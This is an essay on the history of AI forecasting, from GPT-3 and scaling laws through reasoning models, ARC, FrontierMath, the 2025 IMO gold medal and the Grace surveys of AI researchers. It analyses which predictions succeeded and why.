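Then Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few example passages with the missing last word filled in, to make the task clear. This raised its score to 86.4%, but the same examples lowered their smallest model's score by almost 20 points. So a larger model was better partly because it could make use of examples, and no one could have seen this by measuring earlier models without them. The critics had extended the right curve for models used without examples, but GPT-3 did better with them.

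GPT-2 could already learn a little from examples in its input, though it did far worse than models trained specifically for a task. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that this ability would grow with model size, and they built GPT-3 partly to test that hypothesis. Even they were not certain beforehand what it would be able to do.

### First reactions

GPT-3's test scores surprised specialists more than the quality of its writing. In an interview with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the interviewer said it was unsurprising that GPT-3 produced superficially coherent text. But the interviewer also described "really surprisingly good performance" on some standard tests without special training, which had led people to ask whether GPT-3 was intelligent, or at least getting there.

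GPT-2 had prepared people for how well GPT-3 wrote. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike" and compared an older text generator to a dripping tap and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls. GPT-3 was better still. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones, and the participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 86% of the time for articles from a deliberately bad model.

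One of the clearest misjudgments of the period concerned arithmetic. In December 2019 two computational linguists gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the text five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other began a story without giving a number. The linguists concluded that GPT-2 could not solve the problem and argued that no model that learns from text alone could. About five months after the test, GPT-3 added numbers up to 99 without a mistake.

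The linguists reasoned from a theory that a model which sees only text can't connect words to the things they refer to, including numbers. GPT-3 refutes the prediction they drew from this theory, but not the theory itself, since someone can still deny that GPT-3 understands what it adds. They had assumed that getting the right answer requires understanding, as had the designers of the Winograd test and Karpathy in his account of the Obama photograph.

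### An outsider's forecast

Ten months before the linguists' test, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had considered almost the same problem. He asked what would happen if somebody prompted GPT-2 with "What is four thousand and eight plus two thousand and six?" He predicted that GPT-2 would fail, because it couldn't count past five without making mistakes, but he imagined that a very similar program with "a thousand times more training data and computational resources" would succeed. Häggström calls the post "extraordinarily insightful".

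GPT-2 had learned to count to five and to form acronyms, though nobody had set out to teach it either. Alexander reasoned from this that a larger program would learn to do sums from the patterns in many sentences containing the word "plus", because doing sums would help it predict those sentences.

He was right about the direction and roughly right about the difficulty. His example was a four-digit sum, and GPT-3 got only about a quarter of these right, though it did well with smaller numbers. It had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it may not have had quite the resources he specified. He named a condition but gave no date, like the experts who had thought that a concerted effort by a large company would speed up progress in Go.

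Alexander had no inside information and no experience of training language models. He had read about GPT-2's unexpected abilities and thought that more of the same training might produce more of them. The linguists knew much more about language, but they believed their theory had already settled the question. This resembles Tetlock's finding about experts who explain everything with one big idea, though two forecasts are too few to show that relying on the theory caused the linguists' error. Many other outsiders made predictions about AI in 2019, and we remember Alexander's because it came true.

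### The people who bet on size

Some of the people building language models weren't surprised, at least not by the general result, although the argument about frontier researchers implies that they should have been surprised too. In October 2019 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the New Yorker about GPT-2, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Marcus, who disagreed, opened his essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient with this quotation.

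"Amazing things" is too vague to score. The scaling laws are much better evidence, because Kaplan and colleagues published a formula in January 2020 and wrote that they expected larger models to perform better and to learn from fewer examples. GPT-3 appeared four months later and performed close to what the formula predicted. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, guided the scaling-law work throughout and co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Radford, Wu and Rewon Child also worked on all three papers.

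These researchers probably didn't judge progress by how hard their work felt, because they were measuring something that improved steadily while the work stayed hard. A training run can be as troublesome as the last one and still match the curve's prediction. Yudkowsky had complained in 2017 that leading researchers had no models of future progress, but by 2020 one group had a model good enough to plan with.

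There are two reasons not to give them too much credit. They worked on the project as well as the method, and by January 2020 some of them may already have seen early results from GPT-3, so we can't tell how much they predicted and how much they already knew. We also chose them in hindsight, as we did Alexander.

From the scaling curve, OpenAI's researchers could expect GPT-3 to predict text better than GPT-2, and they could reasonably hope that this would help with other tasks. But they couldn't have foreseen from the curve that the model would learn to subtract before it could tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

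### What language researchers believed in 2022

By 2022 GPT-3 was two years old, and newer models were even larger. In May and June of that year, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, for their views on these developments. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* analyses the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years.

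Only 17% of the researchers agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, using any resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This 30-point gap was the largest in the survey.

Language researchers thought that faith in scale was common among their colleagues, when it was rare. They may have had this impression because the few people who held the view were unusually prominent, or because the public was excited about large models. A journalist who asked a typical researcher in 2022 what the field believed would have got a badly distorted answer. The people who were "completely confident" in their guesses about colleagues had the largest average error.

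The statement that 17% agreed with was extremely strong, so the low figure does not by itself show a failed forecast. Someone could expect rapid progress from larger models and still doubt that those models would solve every important problem without new techniques. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

Half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of grammar or meaning, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same about structures that experts design by hand. Michael and colleagues were surprised, because the results implied that the field would turn back from the direction it had been taking. The survey also found that 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last fifty years of linguistics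 or cognitive science. 2030 is still four years away, but even in 2022 the most-cited systems didn't appear to meet this condition.

More than 72% of respondents said the field was concentrating too much on scale, but someone can hold that opinion about priorities and still expect scale to work. Academics made up 73% of the respondents, and an academic who can't afford to train a giant model has good reason to want research money spent on something else.

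The sample also has weaknesses. About 5% of eligible researchers took part, the United States was heavily overrepresented, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter. But the answers came before ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have changed them. They are therefore better evidence of what researchers thought at the time than anything they said a year later.

Expertise in language may have encouraged some of these doubts. A linguist knows how much structure a sentence has, and can easily conclude that a program must have that structure built in. The alternative was that a program could learn the structure it needed from enough text. Method insiders at OpenAI had evidence for this in their loss curves, but to a domain insider the approach might have looked like a refusal to study language.

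### Changing their minds

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, several eminent researchers said publicly that progress had surprised them. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap" that systems like ChatGPT had made. Bengio knew the methods about as well as anyone outside the leading companies could. His statement shows that understanding how neural networks learn didn't enable him to predict when the leap would come, though he gave no earlier predicted date to compare with what happened.

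Hofstadter said in 2023 that he had once felt anything even remotely like a human mind was "hundreds of years" away. Then programs began to reach goals he had thought unreachable. They got better at translation, then at giving intelligible answers to difficult questions, and then even at writing poetry. He said the acceleration had caught him completely off guard and that he now felt "a certain kind of terror".

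Planned Obsolescence presents both men as examples of a wider pattern, in which AI researchers and superforecasters alike underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023. The superforecasters were generalists, and their errors, including those on the difficult benchmarks MATH and MMLU, suggest that people could be too pessimistic about language models without working on them. Hofstadter wasn't a frontier researcher in this sense, because he didn't build such systems or share their makers' daily frustrations, and his forecast of a long timeline came from his beliefs about minds.

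Public reversals are also a biased sample. A famous person who says "I was wrong" is more likely to make news than one who was right all along or who still thinks the excitement is foolish. People may also exaggerate how sure they used to be, because it makes a better story. Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" is his own recollection, as is Wilbur Wright's fifty years.

Some time after Yudkowsky published his essay, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his own views on the risks of AI had changed. He explained that a decade earlier, it had been "far from obvious" that deep learning and reinforcement learning would work so spectacularly on such a variety of problems, just by running on much faster computers with much more data. One of his examples was a program that beat everyone at Go without studying any human games. Many, though not all, of the AI researchers he trusted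 most had also changed their minds.

Aaronson had learned that existing methods could go much further than he had reason to expect. He doesn't say that his earlier view was a mistake, and if the evidence really was unclear ten years before, he may have been no more at fault than the person rolling the twenty-sided die.

Bengio mentions the size of the leap, Hofstadter its speed, and Aaronson the unexpected reach of known methods. None of them explains his surprise by the difficulty of his own work. People don't always know why they misjudged something, so this doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's explanation. But Aaronson's account points to a different error, that of assuming a hard problem must need a new idea when it may only need an old one applied on a larger scale.

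## Reasoning models, 2023 to 2025

Earlier surprises had come from making language models larger, and the next came from adding a second kind of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Ten months later, models of this kind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Not long before, several experts, including some at OpenAI, had said on record that they doubted this would happen.

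### How reasoning models work

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, so it can do more calculation on a hard question only by writing more. By 2022 researchers knew that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their working, known as a chain of thought. But the models' training data contained few examples of someone recovering from a mistake. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one mathematician pointed out that mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so failed attempts rarely get into print.

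Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own examples. Developers start with a large language model and a set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition questions with whole-number answers. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem, and a program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. Training then makes the steps in the successful chains more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. AlphaGo had improved in much the same way when it played against versions of itself, with a won game in place of a correct answer.

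OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025 with a model called R1. An experimental variant, R1-Zero, learned to reason without first seeing worked solutions to copy. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the number of attempts in its training as 16 per question. Each attempt gets a score

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average of r over the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, the attempts don't differ in r, and the model learns nothing from the question.

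This helps to explain how the same idea could fail for years and then work. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in ten attempts, the chance is 81%. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. Anyone who had tried the method with a much weaker model would have had good reason to give up, and would have learned little about its chances with a stronger one.

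During training, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. Longer chains of reasoning leave room to check a result, notice a mistake and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and, after training, with more time to think about each question.

Extra thinking time helps with only some questions. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown contrasts solving a Sudoku puzzle with naming the capital of Bhutan. A Sudoku solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, so a solver can keep trying until something fits. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think about it for two years without working it out. Mathematics and programming are mostly like Sudoku, and o1 improved most in these subjects.

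A larger GPT-3 would have been a different kind of tool from a reasoning model. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law covers only the computing power used in training. With a reasoning model, someone can also use more computing power on a single hard problem, without training a new model. *o1: a technical primer* describes the older scaling laws as a way to use computing power to improve predictions, and the newer ones as a way to use it to improve decisions.

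Extra computation without the extra training had helped less. Google's Minerva, a language model for mathematics, scored 33.6% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. It scored 50.3% when researchers had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. But according to the Stanford slides, this voting stopped helping before 100 attempts. So nobody could have predicted o1's performance by extending the curve for either model size or voting.

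### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had designed a test that he thought larger language models would not pass. Each puzzle in his ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object. Every puzzle is new, so a model can't rely on memorised answers.

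In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, announced a prize of over a million dollars for progress on the test. Patel interviewed them that day in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Chollet said that ordinary people scored about 85%, while language models did very badly. He argued that a language model stores a huge collection of small programs and fetches the one that fits, which looks like reasoning but isn't. For example, he said, models could decode a cipher that shifts each letter three or five places along the alphabet, because those shifts are common on the internet, but failed when the shift was nine. He said the field had "almost nothing" for deliberate thinking, such as planning and reasoning.

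Patel asked whether the largest language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but said it might happen, especially if somebody trained a model on millions of similar puzzles. Knoop expected the test to take years to solve.

Patel then said that friends who believed in language models expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning that turned out to be correct. They thought this would be fairly straightforward and happen within a couple of years. Chollet replied that time would tell, but that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which was close to what Patel had described.

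The first results did not rule out his view. According to a comment on *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, o1 scored 32%. On 20 December 2024, about six months after the interview, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1's successor, o3, solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles within the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model before o1, had scored 5%.

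The higher score cost about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with $26 for the lower one, while a person would do the same work for about $5. The extra computation roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. o3 used 172 times as much computing power for the higher score, which is about seven and a half doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average.

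In the same post, Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He called the result a genuine breakthrough but didn't concede that he had been wrong about language models. He argued that the improvement came from a new design and that GPT-4 could not have done this at any size. In June he had recommended using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs. He now thought o3 did something like this, with chains of thought as the programs.

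Chollet had a point about scale, because four years of larger models had raised the ARC-AGI score only from 0% to 5%. But o3 was further from his proposal than he suggested. He had wanted a program with explicit search as its outer structure, whereas o1 simply writes a longer text, and the technical primer describes it as having no explicit search algorithm. Chollet also thought that such systems depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts. A month later, R1-Zero showed that a model could learn to reason without them.

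OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, which matters for the score, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reported how a version without that training would have done. Chollet had allowed for something like this in June. Even so, he had identified the missing ability fairly well but greatly overestimated how hard it would be to add. Patel's friends knew the same facts and judged the difficulty better.

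Chollet's next forecast was more accurate. He expected o3 to score under 30% on a harder second version of ARC, even with a lot of computing power. In partial tests, a version of o3 that used less computing power scored 4%. He had designed the new ARC to defeat such models, which made the forecast easier, and later models scored much higher on it. When he made the forecast, the first ARC was already nearly useless for telling strong systems apart. A combination of contest entries that used little computing power could solve 81% of its private puzzles.

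### The problems that would resist for years

Epoch AI launched a harder test, FrontierMath, on 8 November 2024. It contains hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and specialists typically need hours or days to solve one. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that every answer is something a computer can check, such as a very large number, and that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models they tested, including an early version of o1, solved more than 2% of the problems, even though the models could write and run programs.

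Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes him as saying that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, who like Tao has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw.

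Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath.

This is a less clear case of a failed prediction by Tao than the dates suggest, though people often cite it as one. Tao was talking about the hardest problems, and a model could solve a quarter of the test without solving any of those. OpenAI had also paid for 300 of the questions and had access to most of their solutions, which is a reason for caution even if nobody trained on them. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the score also came from much longer thinking times than ordinary users could get, and the test marks only final answers. A model can sometimes find the right number without being able to prove that it is right.

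The scores kept rising, and Epoch AI gives the best result at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. The best model still failed to solve nearly 60% of the problems, so Tao could still have been right about the hardest ones. However, that score predates the models of 2026 and greatly understates what AI could do by late 2026, when it was proving conjectures that no mathematician had settled. The Riemann proof appeared two years and twelve days after the launch of FrontierMath. A few textbook-length calculations might still have been unsolved by then, but it would be odd to defend "several years at least" on those grounds.

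Epoch AI's interviews with Tao, Gowers and two other mathematicians help show what they were missing. Tao said that current systems were very bad at learning from a failed attempt and changing strategy, and that some research areas had only about a dozen relevant papers to train on. The mathematicians suggested getting round these obstacles by recording how people correct their mistakes, or by generating artificial proofs with software that checks them. None of them mentioned using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning, although o1 had already been trained this way by the time Epoch AI published the interviews. They described the difficulty accurately, but the solution came from machine learning rather than their own field.

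### A bet on the Olympiad

At the IMO, students have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, one of them AlphaProof, reached silver-medal standard by solving four of the problems. The approach combined a language model with older search methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

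In July 2025 OpenAI gave a general-purpose reasoning model its own version of the International Math Olympiad (IMO) exam, with the same time limits and no tools or internet. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Three former medallists hired by OpenAI marked each proof. The contest's own markers gave Google DeepMind's Gemini the same score. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the IMO's president, who called the solutions "astonishing in many respects".

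Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this result more than three years earlier. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of their bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The prediction market that tracked the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

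Christiano had also worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano had. If an AI won one, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or one bit of credit. If not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. On this evidence alone, readers who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's judgment twice as much. Christiano thought a much smaller change was reasonable because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

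Both men considered the medal unlikely, so it would be misleading to say that Yudkowsky predicted it. Others were less doubtful. One commenter put the chance at 30%, and another thought that most deep-learning researchers without inside information would go above 16%. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% until a reader bet it down to 40%. Few people had traded in it by then, and it behaved oddly at first, so its price is poor evidence of what a larger crowd believed.

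Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, usually the sixth under the rule for choosing it. In 2025 it was a difficult combinatorics problem, and no AI solved it. He set the chance of a gold medal too low, but he was right to distinguish winning gold from solving the hardest problems.

Some of the doubters were much closer to the project. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's attempt, forecast that AI would reach 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to his account reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Minerva passed 30% in 2022. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win IMO gold, and that he thought 2025 was very unlikely.

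Brown remembers a colleague at OpenAI saying, about two months before the contest, that there was "really no chance". The colleague would gladly have accepted odds of two to one against a medal, which means he put the chance below one-third, a much milder opinion than his words suggest. Brown wanted to take the other side, but the colleague declined to bet because he didn't want to be seen betting against his own company's team. He was more pessimistic than Brown even though he had access to OpenAI's models.

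After the medal, the interviewer asked Wei whether models would be solving the Millennium Prize problems within a year. These are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. Wei said they were "still very far away". He was right about the one-year deadline, but the Riemann proof came only about four months after that deadline.

He had reasoned from how long people take. A good student needs a few seconds for a school mathematics problem and about an hour and a half for an IMO problem, while a piece of research takes perhaps 1,500 hours and the Millennium problems have occupied whole fields for lifetimes. Models therefore had to improve by another factor of a thousand just to reach ordinary research. But the interviewer had opened by saying that the time for which models could usefully think about mathematics had grown from a tenth of a minute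 to around 100 minutes in about a year, also a factor of a thousand. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 100,000 minutes, or nearly 1,700 hours, which is more than his figure for a piece of research.

This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and an hour of a model's thinking isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. Brown also noted a practical obstacle, since a test in which a model thinks for a month takes a month to run. But Wei judged how far models still had to go by how hard the work is for people, without considering how fast models were improving. He made this judgment soon after a result that had surprised him, and he knew the method as well as anyone.

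### Brown, Jones and Kokotajlo

Before he worked on language models, Brown built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker. He then helped build Cicero, which reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In February 2023, while still at Meta, he said in Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that developers were spending more and more on training language models but a fixed amount on each answer. He said there would be "huge, huge gains" if somebody found a general way to use extra computation while a model answers.

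Brown was reasoning from games. AlphaGo took around 30 seconds over a move, and when it had to play instantly it was clearly weaker than the best humans. Thinking time had made a similar difference in poker. But each game needed its own search method, and the one that worked for Go was useless for poker. Brown didn't know what a general method would look like, and he gave no date. His prediction was conditional, like Alexander's forecast about larger versions of GPT-2, and somebody met the condition about a year and a half later.

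Andy Jones had already measured part of the effect. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained many small programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that a program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it searched about fifteen times as long during play. Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so the figure of fifteen doesn't carry over to language. But the experiments were cheap and public, and they showed that performance could improve smoothly with search time, as it did with training.

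Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader prediction in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years in AI. In his version of 2025, developers make a large pretrained model part of a bigger system and use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to carry out tasks. That is a fair outline of what companies were doing in 2025. His example was less accurate. In the story, this approach reaches expert level at Diplomacy in 2025, but Cicero was playing at human level by the end of 2022. We can't check his calibration because he wrote a single story without probabilities, but it is much more specific than most forecasts that people later call prophetic.

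At OpenAI, Brown's confidence was unusual. Hunter Lightman, who had worked there mostly on getting models to solve mathematics problems, says he had less faith in the approach at first. He had long wanted to see a model notice that it was stuck and go back, but didn't expect to, because language models "just kind of predict next token". He changed his mind when a newly trained model beat all the team's specialised systems on mathematics tests, and its chains of thought included remarks that it had made a mistake and should step back. Ilge Akkaya, another member of the team, had joined OpenAI to work on robotics because she thought that was the way to general AI.

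Lightman's account is some of the best support so far for the idea that working on a problem makes progress look further off. He knew from daily experience how badly models reasoned, while Brown arrived from another field with a record of successes. Lightman remembers Brown asking several times why they didn't let the model think for longer, and doing so helped each time. But the account involves only two colleagues, who told it after the project had succeeded. Brown also says that much of the earlier research at OpenAI came to nothing, and if o1 had failed too, nobody would have asked him why he had expected it to work.

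### What outsiders could have known

By the summer of 2024, anyone could have put the idea together from public sources. Jones's paper was three years old, and Brown had made his argument on a podcast. Chollet recalls in his post on o3 that Demis Hassabis hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was working on something similar. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI researchers had warned their board about a breakthrough known as Q*. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* describes o1 as a continuation of that work.

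If that is right, people inside OpenAI had encouraging results at least ten months before o1 came out. During those months, outsiders knew of the idea but hadn't seen the evidence that it worked. They would have known of other ideas with serious supporters, such as Chollet's program search or the formal proofs behind AlphaProof, and they had little reason to be sure this one would succeed. Knoop complained in June 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing technical details, and OpenAI later hid o1's full chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

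After September 2024, lack of access is a weaker explanation for why researchers didn't foresee breakthroughs. By then OpenAI had published evidence that o1 improved with more training and more thinking time, and DeepSeek made a working method public in January 2025. When Tao commented on FrontierMath, he couldn't have known o3's score, but he could have known that a new method had just appeared and that its developers were still far from its limits. Even so, he couldn't have predicted from o1's published results what o3 would score on a test where the early version of o1 solved almost nothing.

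There was hardly any secret to know about the Olympiad result. Wei says that the ideas came together about six months before and that the final push lasted two months. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* calls the project a "long bet". Willison records that OpenAI announced the score within days of the exam, after the award ceremony. Brown wrote that people at a leading company usually know what its models can do months before everyone else, but that this result surprised many researchers at OpenAI too. Those researchers had access and knew of the idea, but had judged that it wouldn't work so soon.

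Reasoning models also surprised mathematicians who could already use them. In 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono was at a meeting where mathematicians tried to invent problems that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. Scientific American reports that he gave it what he considered a good PhD-level problem, an open question in his field, and watched "in stunned silence" as it read the literature, tried a simpler version and then solved the full problem. Reasoning models had been on sale for months by then, and Ono could have had much the same experience earlier by giving one a problem from his own research.

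## How researchers' forecasts of AI have scored, 2016 to 2026

We know about Ken Ono's amazement and Alexander Wei's doubts because somebody described them afterwards. Researchers whose expectations came true had less to tell. Finding out how well researchers forecast in general requires asking a large group in advance and keeping every answer. Several organisations have done this for AI since 2016, and we can now score some of those forecasts.

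### Three surveys, and several answers to one question

The survey that Yudkowsky cited in 2017 was the first of a series. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe writing to 1,634 people, of whom about a fifth replied. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of two events:

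| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace calls the first event high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do the work both better and more cheaply than people. The gap that Yudkowsky noted in the 2016 answers, 44 years against 121, persisted in the later surveys, even though the two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated.

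Even the HLMI question produced different answers depending on how it was asked. In 2023, some researchers were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Researchers were also asked how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and extending that rate gave a median of 19 years. Anyone who reports "what AI researchers expect" is choosing one of these numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the question, because they worked on things like vision programs or robot arms.

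The dates are still relevant to the argument because the wording stayed the same between surveys. If researchers judged the distance to HLMI by how hard their work felt, their estimate should have stayed at about 45 years. It fell to 37 years in 2022, a drop roughly equal to the time that had passed, and then to 24 years in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the two original ones answered similarly to the other respondents. As Grace had argued against Yudkowsky, a profession's opinion can change a lot before AGI arrives.

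### Whose job goes last?

The 2016 survey also provides a rough test of whether being close to the work makes people pessimistic. If it does, we might expect the most established researchers to give later dates. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's HLMI date. Where people took their first degree mattered far more. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who studied in Asia and 74 years for those who studied in North America.

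Seniority and citations are poor measures of closeness to the research, since a famous professor may spend less time on failed experiments than a doctoral student. The best-known researchers were also less likely to reply to the survey. Respondents had about 2,700 citations on average, compared with 4,500 for a sample of those who didn't answer. The results therefore represent ordinary conference authors better than they represent the field's leaders.

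The answers about particular jobs fit the argument much better. Researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace lorry drivers in about 11 years, shop assistants in 20, surgeons in 41 and AI researchers in 124. Those who had studied in Europe expected it to take 46 years for surgeons and 80 for AI researchers, and those who had studied in Asia expected 31 and 109. The 2023 respondents similarly named computing and mathematical occupations most often as the last to be automated, followed by those in the sciences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, in the preprint of the later paper).

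If people give longer forecasts for jobs that feel harder, we should expect AI researchers to predict, as they did, that surgery will be automated before AI research, because they know the hidden difficulties of their own job and see a surgeon's mainly from the outside. But a job that consists of finding new methods may also be harder to automate than one with established procedures. Nobody asked surgeons whether they think surgery will outlast AI research, which would help show which explanation is right. The researchers have since become less sure of their own position. In the later surveys, they gave an earlier date for AI researchers than in 2016, and later dates for lorry drivers, shop assistants and surgeons.

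### Were the 2016 milestones "just right"?

We can't score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower feats, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a good school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right". By his count, six feats came earlier than the researchers expected and six came later. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They were 90% sure that a program would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and none had. They expected the school essay in 2023, and Alexander marked it as achieved that year.

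This balance depends partly on when he counted, which was 2023. All six early arrivals were among the fifteen feats in his table forecast for 2026, and the other nine couldn't yet be late. The researchers had expected nine different feats by 2022. None of these came early, and five still hadn't happened. So the researchers were too hopeful about the feats they thought were close and too cautious about at least some that they placed ten years away. But the subjects may matter more than the length of the forecasts, since the overdue feats were mostly in games and robotics, and most of the early ones were not.

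Levermore (2023) used a fairer method, comparing the number of feats the researchers should have expected by February 2023 with the number that had happened. Their probabilities added up to about nine, and he judged that ten had happened. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if the dates had been closer by the same factor. Levermore found no sign that their predicted dates were generally too late or too early.

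But 0.21 isn't much of an achievement. Imagine someone who knew nothing about the individual feats except that about nine of the 32 would happen, and who therefore gave each a 28% chance. That person's score would have been

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.22

When Levermore shuffled the researchers' dates at random among the feats, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about the order in which AI would achieve them. He also scored them a little harshly, because he rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. Still, they were much better at predicting how many feats AI would achieve than which ones.

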